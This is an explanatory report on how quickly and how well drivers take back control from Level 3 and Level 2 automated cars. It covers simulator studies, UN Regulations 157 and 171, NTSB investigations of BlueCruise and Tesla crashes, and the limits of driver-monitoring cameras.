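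In simulators, drivers given five or seven seconds' warning to take over typically look at the road within about a second and touch the wheel within two. They may take longer to understand the scene, and no sensor can directly record when they have.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car can no longer handle the situation. Takeover time is how long the driver takes to start braking or steering, or to press a button that switches the system off. Takeover time has to be shorter than the time budget because the manoeuvre takes time too. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs 69 metres to stop, a distance it would otherwise cover in about two seconds. With a five-second budget, the driver must therefore start braking within 2.9 seconds to stop before reaching an obstacle.

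### Five seconds or seven

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) compared two time budgets for taking over. Thirty-two BMW employees did a search task on a screen while a simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to monitor it unless it issued a request. A vehicle ahead then swerved to reveal a crash blocking the lane, and the car issued a takeover request at the same moment. Half of the participants had five seconds before they would hit the crashed vehicles, and half had seven. Another group drove the same route manually and got no warning sound.

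| | Automated, 5 s | Automated, 7 s | Manual, 5 s | Manual, 7 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 15 | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Average time to first braking | 2.1 s | 3.1 s | – | – |
| Average time to first steering | 2.3 s | 3.7 s | – | – |
| Average peak acceleration | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds to take over instead of five waited about one second longer before braking, so they gained only about one second for the manoeuvre. They still braked or swerved about twice as hard as manual drivers who had five seconds, so the extra time did not make up for their earlier inattention to the road.

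Only a minority of drivers in each automated group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty, so this mistake caused no collisions, but on a busy road some of them could have hit another car. Three of the drivers given less time to take over stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder, although neither was necessary.

The manual groups were very small, and the participants were young (28 on average) and worked for a carmaker. Older or less confident drivers might have done worse. But a real car would rarely have to hand over control so close to a crash, and current regulations require it to brake on its own when a crash is imminent.

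### How long drivers take

Later researchers have tested many more situations. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition. These averages ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds, with a mean of 2.7 seconds.

Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which makes it easier to identify causes.

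| Change in conditions | Average effect on takeover time |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
| A handheld device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed before the request | 1.19 s slower |
| A visual task that leaves the hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| A second takeover instead of a first | 1.00 s faster |
| A request with sound instead of a visual signal alone | 1.41 s faster |

The figures for closed eyes and sound each come from five or fewer studies, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Practice may matter most on real roads, because participants in an experiment may face several takeover requests in an hour, while the owner of a good Level 3 car might go weeks without one. Averages that include repeated takeovers therefore probably overstate how quickly drivers would take over in daily use.

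Drivers take much longer to resume control when nothing is urgent. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 people to take over in a simulator without time pressure, either after reading a newspaper or while monitoring the system. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At the simulated speed of 70 mph, the car covered 800 metres during the slowest takeover. Drivers who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more.

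A driver who takes 25.7 seconds to take over may not have needed that long. With no danger ahead, they may have finished reading a paragraph first. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation. The distinction also affects the time budget, because drivers given extra seconds by a carmaker will use some of them to respond less urgently. This is acceptable if they use the time to understand the road, but not if they spend it on the phone.

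### Why the average is a poor guide

The time allowed for taking back control has to work for slow drivers as well as average ones. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues cite the argument that designing for the average driver excludes a large share of drivers, because takeover times have a long tail. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) likewise advises designers to consider the range of times, not just the average.

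The table illustrates the problem by comparing two made-up groups of drivers whose takeover times are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve. Half of Group A take over within 3 seconds, and half of Group B within 3.5 seconds. The spread (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.6 for Group A and 0.3 for Group B. Both groups average about 3.6 seconds.

| Time since the request | Distance at 130 km/h | Group A still not in control | Group B still not in control |
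|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 181 m | 20% | 12% |
| 7 s | 253 m | 8% | 1% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 2% | 0.02% |

If drivers had seven seconds to take over, about eight times as many in Group A would run out of time, although the average takeover times are almost equal. If a fleet of cars sent Group A 10,000 takeover requests a day, about 220 drivers a day would still not have taken over after ten seconds.

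Small experiments often miss drivers who need more than ten seconds to take over. A study of 20 people from Group A would have a 64% chance of including no such drivers. Zhang and colleagues found that many of the studies they analyzed had about 20 participants. Their analysis also used averages, and Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer. They add that collisions are outliers in the distribution of takeover times.

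Zhang and colleagues found that the average and spread of drivers' response times tend to rise together (a correlation of 0.82). A change that speeds up the average response, such as adding sound, may therefore also help the slowest drivers. Engineers should still check this directly, since a change could help people who are already quick and do little for someone who is half asleep.

### Driving badly after taking over

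A driver can take over quickly and still drive badly. Researchers judge the quality of a takeover by how hard the driver brakes or swerves, how close they come to a collision, whether they check the mirrors, and how steadily they keep to the lane. In Kunze and colleagues' fog experiment, researchers who compared only reaction times would have missed most of the benefit of the confidence display.

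Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, in *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, measured how long poor driving lasts after a person takes back control. Twenty people answered trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. The car signalled them to take over 5 or 10 seconds before a hazard, or 30 seconds before a motorway exit. The researchers then tracked each driver's speed, steering, lane position and gaze in five-second intervals.

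Drivers needed 15 to 25 seconds after physically taking over to return to normal driving. A car at 130 km/h covers 540 to 900 metres in that time. The hazards themselves may cause part of the delay, since anyone steering around a slow vehicle will drive unusually for a while. But the result suggests a car should not hand over control just before a difficult stretch, even if its driver can grip the wheel in three seconds.

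For a planned exit, the car can prompt the driver to take over earlier. At roadworks, it could slow down before the handover so that the driver reaches the cones at a lower speed. It could also withdraw its steering assistance gradually, as in haptic shared control. The driver would need to know that the assistance is temporary, or they might relax again.

### Early notices and louder alarms

A single alarm has to be urgent enough to get a response, but that urgency may startle the driver into braking or swerving too hard. A graded request starts gently and becomes more urgent. The table gives an example for a car at 130 km/h.

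| Time before the car's limit | Distance | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 1,444 m | A spoken notice, "Roadworks ahead, please get ready" |
| 20 s | 722 m | An alarm and an instruction to take over |
| 16 s | 578 m | A louder alarm and a tug on the seat belt |
| 10 s | 361 m | A brief jolt of the brakes, then the car starts to stop |

Schwarz and colleagues describe a test-track study, funded by the US road-safety regulator, that used a four-stage request to take over, starting with a notice to prepare for manual control and ending with a red alert. Drivers responded after 17 seconds on average, compared with just over 2 seconds for a single urgent alarm. They probably took longer because the first notice came with a countdown showing they had time, not because they were less able to respond.

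The slower response to graded requests is useful if drivers spend those seconds looking at the road, but dangerous if they learn to ignore the alerts before the red one, because they will then be no better prepared than with a single alarm. Researchers who test graded requests should therefore record when drivers look up and what they look at, as well as when they take over.

Early notices are also less likely to be right. A car's sensors cannot detect cones 1.4 kilometres away, so the first notice must come from a map or reports from other vehicles. Suppose a map lists 40 sets of roadworks along a driver's usual routes, and the car will need help at only 10 of them. If it gives notice at all 40, three out of four notices will be unnecessary. Preparing every time would leave the driver with little benefit from automation, but a driver who stops preparing will be slower to take over when the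 car does need help.

One remedy for this "cry wolf" effect is to make the early notice sound different from the alarm, so that drivers who learn to doubt the notice still obey the alarm. The car could also announce when it no longer needs help, which would show drivers that there was a reason for the notice. Early notice works best for motorway exits and the ends of approved routes, because the car has their exact locations.

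A car could also adjust the timing of the handover to the driver's readiness. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that a driver holding a phone takes over a second longer on average to resume control, and a camera could detect the phone. Readiness is harder to detect when a driver is awake and empty-handed but deep in thought.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

The main international rules for Level 3 cars are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). They cover automated lane-keeping systems on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The regulation took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It originally limited these systems to 60 km/h, but an amendment listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) raised the limit to 130 km/h. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change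 lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand". When the car must issue one depends on the reason:

- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if nobody responds.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the request must come as soon as the car detects it.
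- If a failure prevents the system from meeting the regulation, the car must issue the request immediately.

The request to take over driving must combine a visual signal with a sound or a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. Within four seconds, the request must become stronger and include a signal the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. Any film or game on the car's displays must stop when the request begins, but this does not affect a phone in the driver's hand.

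The car keeps driving during the request. If the driver doesn't respond, the car must wait at least ten seconds after the request begins before starting the minimal risk manoeuvre, unless it has a severe failure. It then switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². From 130 km/h, driving for ten seconds and then stopping at that rate takes 524 metres, so the car must issue a request for a planned exit at least that far ahead.

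An unplanned event may be closer. If a car travelling at 130 km/h first detects the cones 250 metres ahead, it would reach them in about 7 seconds without braking. If it brakes steadily at 2.2 m/s² from the start of the request, the driver gets the full ten seconds and the car reaches the cones at 50 km/h. The regulation allows this braking.

The car must also be able to stop by itself for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane, at any speed the system operates at. It would therefore have to stop for the crash in Gold and colleagues' experiment even if the driver did nothing. This is the regulation's most important protection, because a driver who is slow to take over need not cause a collision.

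### Checking that someone can take over

The system must also monitor whether the driver is available. If the driver unbuckles their seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second, the system issues a takeover request. It also looks for signs such as blinking, deliberate movements of the head or body, and use of the controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, it issues a takeover request.

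Together, these limits allow a car to travel for up to 55 seconds after its driver falls asleep, or 2 kilometres at 130 km/h, before it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre. The car has to drive safely during that time.

The checks are better at detecting drivers who are asleep or absent than drivers who are unprepared, because someone absorbed in a phone game still blinks and moves. The regulation partly addresses this at the handover. If a driver responds to a request by taking the wheel, the system may switch off only once it confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can pass this check without yet understanding the scene, but it should prevent a handover to someone who takes the wheel while still looking at their phone.

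After the handover, the car may reduce its steering support gradually, but it may not switch automatically to a system that keeps steering or controlling the speed. This makes the driver less likely to think the car is still driving itself.

A minimal risk manoeuvre still carries risk, because a car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the people in it and behind it. The regulation lists the hard shoulder, the slowest lane and the car's own lane among the possible places to stop. A driver who ignores a request to take over cannot use the system again until they restart the car, which may encourage them to respond next time.

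### Carmakers retreat and return

Few people can buy a car with a Level 3 system, and two of the carmakers that pioneered the technology are withdrawing theirs. BMW is dropping Personal Pilot from the updated 7 Series in 2026, and S&P Global reported in April that Mercedes-Benz was expected to drop Drive Pilot from the updated S-Class and EQS. Autohaus' *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, published in November 2026, also describes both companies as leaving Level 3 for now. Mercedes is the only carmaker to have offered Level 3 in the United States, according to a February 2026 Reuters report carried by TimesLIVE. Mercedes plans an improved system in a few years. Stellantis shelved its Level 3 system before selling it.

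The systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and for a long time worked only at speeds up to 60 km/h, in good weather and on approved German motorways. For someone who pays €6,500 and keeps the car for five years, each hour of use would cost €65 at 20 hours a year, or €6.50 at 200 hours a year. Mercedes later raised its limit in Germany to 95 km/h, but drivers still could not use the system on most trips.

Legal approval has also been slow. Countries must write UN Regulation 157 into national law before drivers can use these systems on the road, and S&P Global lists Croatia, the Czech Republic and Germany among the few that have.

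Other carmakers still plan to enter the market. Ford intends to offer an eyes-off system on affordable electric cars from 2028. General Motors announced in October 2025 that its own system would also arrive in 2028, and Honda plans to offer one too. China's government cleared a car with Level 3 capability for the first time in December 2025. Volkswagen aims to put Level 3 in customers' cars there in the second half of 2027, according to Carscoops' *Volkswagen’s Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*. China still prohibits hands-free driving at Level 3, S&P Global notes. Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel should be able to take control of it sooner, but they may still need as much time to understand what is happening on the road.

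BMW and Mercedes are expanding Level 2 systems. Under the European Union's text of UN Regulation 171, these systems assist drivers, who remain responsible for driving. S&P Global expects more advanced Level 2 systems to spread much faster than Level 3 systems until at least 2030.

### Is the handover workable?

Critics of Level 3 argue that it combines most of the difficulty of full automation with an unreliable human backup. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told Reuters that the car must recognise that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving for at least six seconds, and probably much longer, until they take over. He thinks it makes more sense to offer Level 4, which needs no handover, in enough conditions to be useful.

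The takeover research supports part of this criticism. A few drivers will always be slow to take over, and many who respond quickly will drive badly for a while afterwards. Bainbridge's argument about fading skills applies too, since people who let the car do most of their motorway driving will get less practice for when they need to drive themselves.

Supporters reply that Level 3 gives people something they want. Doug Field, a senior Ford executive, told Reuters that eyes-off driving could start saving drivers time immediately and at an affordable price. A well-designed system can also stop by itself, so it does not rely on the driver responding quickly. Level 3 may be safer than Level 2 in one respect, because the driver does not have to watch for rare failures for hours. Reuters and S&P Global attribute the recent withdrawals mainly to cost, weak demand and narrow limits on use, so the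 withdrawals are not good evidence that handovers are unsafe.

Cost is a more immediate obstacle. According to a McKinsey survey cited by Reuters, developing a motorway Level 3 system costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system that also works in cities. John Krafcik, a former head of Waymo who sits on the board of the carmaker Rivian, said that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 find "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". S&P Global expects cheaper sensors, more powerful computers and better AI tools to improve the economics, but still expects slow growth.

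The two sides disagree less about safety than they seem to, because the best way to deal with a slow driver is to build a car that can manage longer without one. If a car can change lanes, reach the hard shoulder and stop there in any traffic, the takeover request is largely a matter of convenience. But such a car is close to Level 4 and loses much of the cost advantage of relying on a person. A car that can only brake in its lane is cheaper, but its safety depends more on the driver's response.

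Liability is harder to settle. S&P Global says the manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system is driving, which gives carmakers a reason to limit where it works. A law-journal article cited by Reuters says responsibility for a crash is still unclear in the United States. The difficulty is greatest just after a handover. Suppose a driver takes the wheel eight seconds after a request and hits a cone four seconds later. The data recorder required by UN Regulation 157 can show who was in control at the time, but not whether the driver had understood the road. If Schwarz and colleagues' estimate of 15 to 25 seconds is right, a law that transferred all responsibility when the driver took the wheel would hold many drivers to a standard they could not yet meet.

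## Keeping drivers attentive while the car drives

Unlike a Level 3 car, a Level 2 car may give no warning before it needs help, so the driver has to notice the danger and act in time. The car may drive for weeks without needing help, which gives the driver little reason to keep watching.

Hazards are also harder to notice when they are rare. In one laboratory study, half of the driving clips contained a hazard, and people could usually detect it from less than half a second of video. In another, only 1% of the clips contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time when they saw the clips briefly. A driver on a clear motorway may meet hazards even less often. Carmakers therefore use driver monitoring, which senses a driver's gaze, hands or posture to judge whether they are attending to the road.

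### From sensor to alarm

The simplest monitor checks for hands on the steering wheel by measuring how hard the driver is turning it. If it detects no force for a set time, the car displays a warning. The monitor can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and it doesn't track where the driver is looking. Before a fatal 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, a Tesla's Autopilot system was on for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

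A camera gives more direct evidence of attention. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates which zone the driver is looking at, such as the windscreen, the centre screen or the footwell. It counts only glances at the windscreen as attentive.

If the driver looks away from the road for five seconds, the car displays a message and usually sounds a chime. It then adds a continuous sound and a signal the driver can feel. If the driver still doesn't look back, the car brakes to 10 km/h or to a stop. Some carmakers also temporarily lock drivers out of the system after they ignore several warnings.

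Ford's camera system detects distraction but not drowsiness or intoxication. No camera can detect what a driver expects the car to do, and drivers sometimes see a hazard but don't react because they think the car will.

A more basic flaw was that a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver who looked away for 4.8 seconds at a time could watch the road for only 4% of the trip and never get an alert. Much shorter glances away from the road can be dangerous. In a simulator study of manual driving, people who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of 2 seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and did not crash.

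### Two crashes with BlueCruise

BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, allows hands-free driving at up to 80 mph on Ford-approved motorways. In early 2024, two Mach-Es using it hit stationary cars eight days apart. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary Vehicles* (2026) reconstructs both crashes.

| | San Antonio, 24 February | Philadelphia, 3 March |
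|---|---|---|
| Time | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph (roadworks) |
| Deaths | 1 | 2 |
| Alerts to look at the road | 29 and 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Centre screen for 4 s, road for 1 s | Windscreen throughout |
| How the software rated the driver | Attentive | Attentive |
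| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

The San Antonio driver was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. A Honda had stopped in his lane on a straight, lit road, where he could have seen it for about 12 seconds. Another driver had just changed lanes to avoid it. In the last five seconds, the San Antonio driver looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance reset the timer, even though it was too short for him to recognise the danger.

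The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The true figure may be a few seconds lower, because the glance that triggered the first alert began before that period. The Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit, which may explain why he had stopped, but investigators could not determine why.

The Philadelphia driver was drunk. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis. A photo the car's camera took two seconds before the crash shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

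Investigators tested this position in a similar car. When a person looked straight at a phone held there, the software consistently recorded them as looking through the windscreen. The camera could not capture anything between the top of the wheel and the glass. The test shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert, but it does not establish that she did. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and the NTSB could not examine the phone itself.

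Her speed also made the stopped cars harder to avoid. At 71 mph, she could see them around the curve for about five seconds, compared with almost eight at the speed limit. A car ahead that swerved around them may have shortened this time further. BlueCruise stayed on in the roadworks, and drivers could choose whether to use a feature that adjusted the car's speed to the limit. Even with that feature on, she could have set the car to drive at 65 mph there, still above the limit.

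Neither car detected the danger in time. Above 65 mph, Ford's adaptive cruise control was designed not to slow down for stationary vehicles, because it might mistake a sign or bridge for a car and brake unnecessarily. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate, and the NTSB judged that it probably could not respond to a stationary car at night and at motorway speed.

The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph threshold, so even a driver who had read the manual could have used BlueCruise at 75 mph without knowing that the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car.

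### The finding and Ford's reply

On 31 March 2026, the NTSB found that overreliance on BlueCruise had contributed to both drivers' failure to respond. In San Antonio, overreliance led to distraction, probably by the navigation system. In Philadelphia, the NTSB blamed alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone. It attributed that distraction to overreliance and misuse. It also blamed Ford for allowing such a high speed in roadworks.

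The evidence of overreliance is stronger in the San Antonio crash than in the Philadelphia one. The San Antonio driver knew how BlueCruise worked and kept looking back at the screen after two alerts, though people also look at navigation screens for too long in ordinary cars. The Philadelphia driver might have crashed even without automation, since alcohol-impaired driving plays a part in about 30% of US road deaths. The NTSB did not interview either driver, so it inferred their trust from their behaviour.

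The NTSB asked Ford to improve its driver monitoring so that it counts repeated short glances, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at a phone in front of it, and gives alerts sooner. It also asked Ford to keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. The changes would apply to new vehicles.

A Ford spokesperson said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" (Skores, *NTSB says 'automation overreliance' contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*). Ford promised to consider the recommendations seriously. The spokesperson's statement doesn't contradict the NTSB's criticism, because the timer and the speed settings worked as Ford had designed them.

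The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, to require better monitoring in all new Level 2 cars. The NTSB wants these cars to record what the system was doing and notify the carmaker of serious crashes. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Official crash counts could easily miss less serious cases.

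### An override without informed control

On 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house, killing a person inside. The driver had been using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's Level 2 system. The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report issued in July, found that he had overridden the system by fully pressing the accelerator. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

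The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out. An engineer reading the car's log, however, would see a person taking control from the machine. The article also says his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which might suggest that he wanted the car to go faster. He could also have pressed the wrong pedal. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, although the article says the agency blamed the driver.

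Pressing a pedal does not show that a driver understands the situation. Level 2 cars generally let the driver's input override the software because the driver is responsible for the car. A car could still limit sudden full acceleration towards a house, but it would have to let the driver accelerate out of danger.

### Attention on ordinary roads

Studies of people driving real cars for weeks suggest that Level 2 systems increase distraction. Fleet Management Weekly's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a month-long study by the IIHS and MIT. When the system was on, drivers were much more likely to check their phones, eat or do other things with their hands and eyes.

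The IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes three groups of drivers who used Volvo's Pilot Assist. One group was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system. That figure did not fall in the second half of the month-long study, so the system's novelty is unlikely to explain it.

More capable systems may make drivers less attentive. A 2025 study by Reagan and colleagues, which the NTSB cites, found that drivers did considerably more secondary tasks with a later system that steered for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same carmaker. In another 2025 study, by Mueller and colleagues, drivers who were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel got a warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about every three minutes at 60 mph.

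These studies do not show that the distraction caused more crashes. Drivers may choose easy moments to look away, and the car may prevent some mistakes that an unassisted driver would make. In a 2023 field study by LeBlanc and colleagues, Cadillac drivers braked hard less often with General Motors' Super Cruise on than when driving manually, but they may have switched it on mainly when traffic was calm.

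### Do these systems prevent crashes?

Carmakers often present driver assistance as a safety benefit. Tesla, for example, has published figures showing how far its cars travel between crashes with the system on, alongside the average for US driving. These comparisons can mislead because drivers use the systems mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million miles in towns. If 90% of the miles with the system on are on motorways, compared with 30% of the miles without it, the crash rates are:

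With the system: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 per million miles

Without it: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1 per million miles

The comparison makes the system appear to prevent 58% of crashes when it prevents none. Differences in the drivers' ages, in the cars' brakes and headlights, and in which crashes get reported can also distort the comparison.

Jessica Cicchino of the IIHS compared police-reported crash rates for BMW and Nissan vehicles in 17 US states from 2013 to 2022 to see whether partial automation prevents crashes. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist, a Level 2 system, hit the vehicle in front 62% less often than Rogues without any crash-avoidance features, the IIHS reported in 2024. But the difference was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have less reason to use the system and its lane centring often doesn't work. The result may therefore be due to other features of the cars, such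 as better headlights, or to differences between their drivers.

Insurance data have a similar weakness. According to Work Truck, insurers' claims do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was on. Minor collisions in car parks and towns could therefore hide a real benefit on motorways. This evidence does not prove that partial automation raises or lowers crash rates.

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Rise of the machines*, between Waymo's driverless cars and human drivers in the same areas and years. They read descriptions of the Waymo crashes and excluded those that people would not normally report to the police. The driverless cars had 68% fewer reportable crashes per mile. This result does not apply to Level 2, because the Waymo cars had no driver whose attention could lapse, but researchers could use similar matching for Level 2 if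 carmakers released the necessary data.

### European rules and American investigations

UN Regulation 171, which the European Union applies, sets requirements that Level 2 systems must meet before carmakers can sell them. The system must check that the driver is still engaged in driving. If they are not, the car must warn them with increasing urgency and, if they still don't respond, bring itself to a stop. If a driver repeatedly fails to respond, the system must stay unavailable until they restart the car. Carmakers must also not mislead customers about what a system can do.

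A separate EU rule requires cars to warn distracted drivers even when driving manually. It has applied to new models since 2024 and to all new cars since July 2026. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates new cars for safety, sets a higher standard for its top ratings. The NTSB compares Euro NCAP's criteria with the Ford system in the two crashes.

| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP's criteria |
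|---|---|---|
| Continuous look away before an alert | 5 s | 3 s |
| Repeated short glances away | Not counted | Alert after a total of 10 s within 30 s |
| Look at the road needed to reset the count | 0.2 s | 2 s |
| Phone held high on the steering wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

These criteria would close the loopholes in Ford's timer, but it is less certain that they would have prevented the San Antonio crash. If the driver had looked at the road for two seconds between the first two alerts, the short-glance rule might not have triggered another. Another alert also might not have helped, because he had returned to the screen after both earlier ones.

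The United States has no equivalent standard for driver monitoring. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA can investigate and seek a recall if it suspects a defect. The NTSB, which can only make recommendations, asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop monitoring standards and then require them, but NHTSA was still doing research when the BlueCruise report came out. NTSB member Thomas Chapman accused NHTSA of a "lack of leadership", Shepardson reported. NHTSA said it would review the recommendations and had three BlueCruise investigations pending.

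Investigating after the fact lets carmakers introduce new features quickly, but problems can take years to correct. In March 2026, NHTSA expanded an investigation covering about 3.2 million Teslas, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). The agency is examining whether the cars detect when glare or dust is blinding their cameras, and whether they warn the driver.

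The article also describes a Tesla that drove through a closed section of motorway in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 and hit a parked police car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. If it was, they will need to find out why the car's monitoring did not stop a sleeping driver from using it.

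### Names and training

The AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020) reports an experiment in which different introductions to the same system changed how people drove with it. Researchers gave 90 drivers short training on Super Cruise under one of two false names. Half learned about "AutonoDrive" from material that emphasised convenience and what the system could do. The rest learned about "DriveAssist" from material that emphasised the system's limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

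The AutonoDrive group was more likely to wrongly believe that the car would respond to hazards such as a construction worker standing in the road. On a 31-mile motorway drive, they kept their hands off the wheel and feet off the pedals for longer. They were also more likely to take five seconds or more to respond when the system switched off unexpectedly. Many of the differences in understanding remained after the drive, and some had grown.

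The experiment changed the name and the training together, so it can't show how much the name mattered. The drivers also had a researcher beside them and used the system only once. Still, the experiment is good evidence that a technically accurate introduction can leave people overtrusting a car. Tesla added "(Supervised)" to "Full Self-Driving" after regulators and experts complained that the original name was misleading, according to Condon (2026), in *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room*. The new name is an improvement, but owners may learn more from months of smooth driving than from the added word.

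Training has a similar limit, because a driver can understand that a car needs supervision and still stop supervising it. The NTSB concluded that unfamiliarity with the system did not cause either BlueCruise crash or the earlier Level 2 crashes it had investigated. This conclusion is more convincing for the San Antonio crash than the Philadelphia one, because the NTSB could not establish how well the Philadelphia driver knew BlueCruise.

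### Alerts, lockouts and limits

Alerts make drivers respond, but often only as much as the monitor requires. IIHS president David Harkey warned that drivers can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", Fleet Management Weekly reported. The San Antonio driver's glances similarly satisfied a camera system, whether or not he knew it. A monitor that requires a longer look at the road should be harder to satisfy by habit.

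Lockouts give drivers a stronger reason to cooperate, because drivers who ignore the alerts lose the convenience they wanted. But lockouts work only on behaviour the monitor can detect, so they would not have affected a driver holding a phone out of view of Ford's camera. There is also little direct evidence of how much a lockout improves attention beyond the effect of the alerts that precede it. Carmakers could test this before selling a system. General Motors already measures volunteers' eye movements, heart stress and sweating in a driving simulator, according to KSAT's *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'* (2026).

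How a car shares steering can also affect attention. The IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that drivers whose systems stayed on when they steered were more willing to put their hands on the wheel or steer when a situation looked difficult than drivers whose systems switched off. Allowing manual steering may be a simple way to keep people involved, but it does little for someone driving hands-free.

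Limits on where and how fast the system works are the most dependable of these measures, because they do not rely on the driver's cooperation. BlueCruise already allowed hands-free driving only on approved roads, yet both crashes happened on approved roads. The limits need to match what the car can handle at that moment. Ford could switch off hands-free driving in roadworks, or cap it at a speed from which the car can reliably stop for a stationary vehicle. Drivers would dislike a low cap on a 70 mph motorway, and some would drive manually instead, but the cap would protect people even when the driver and the camera both missed the danger.
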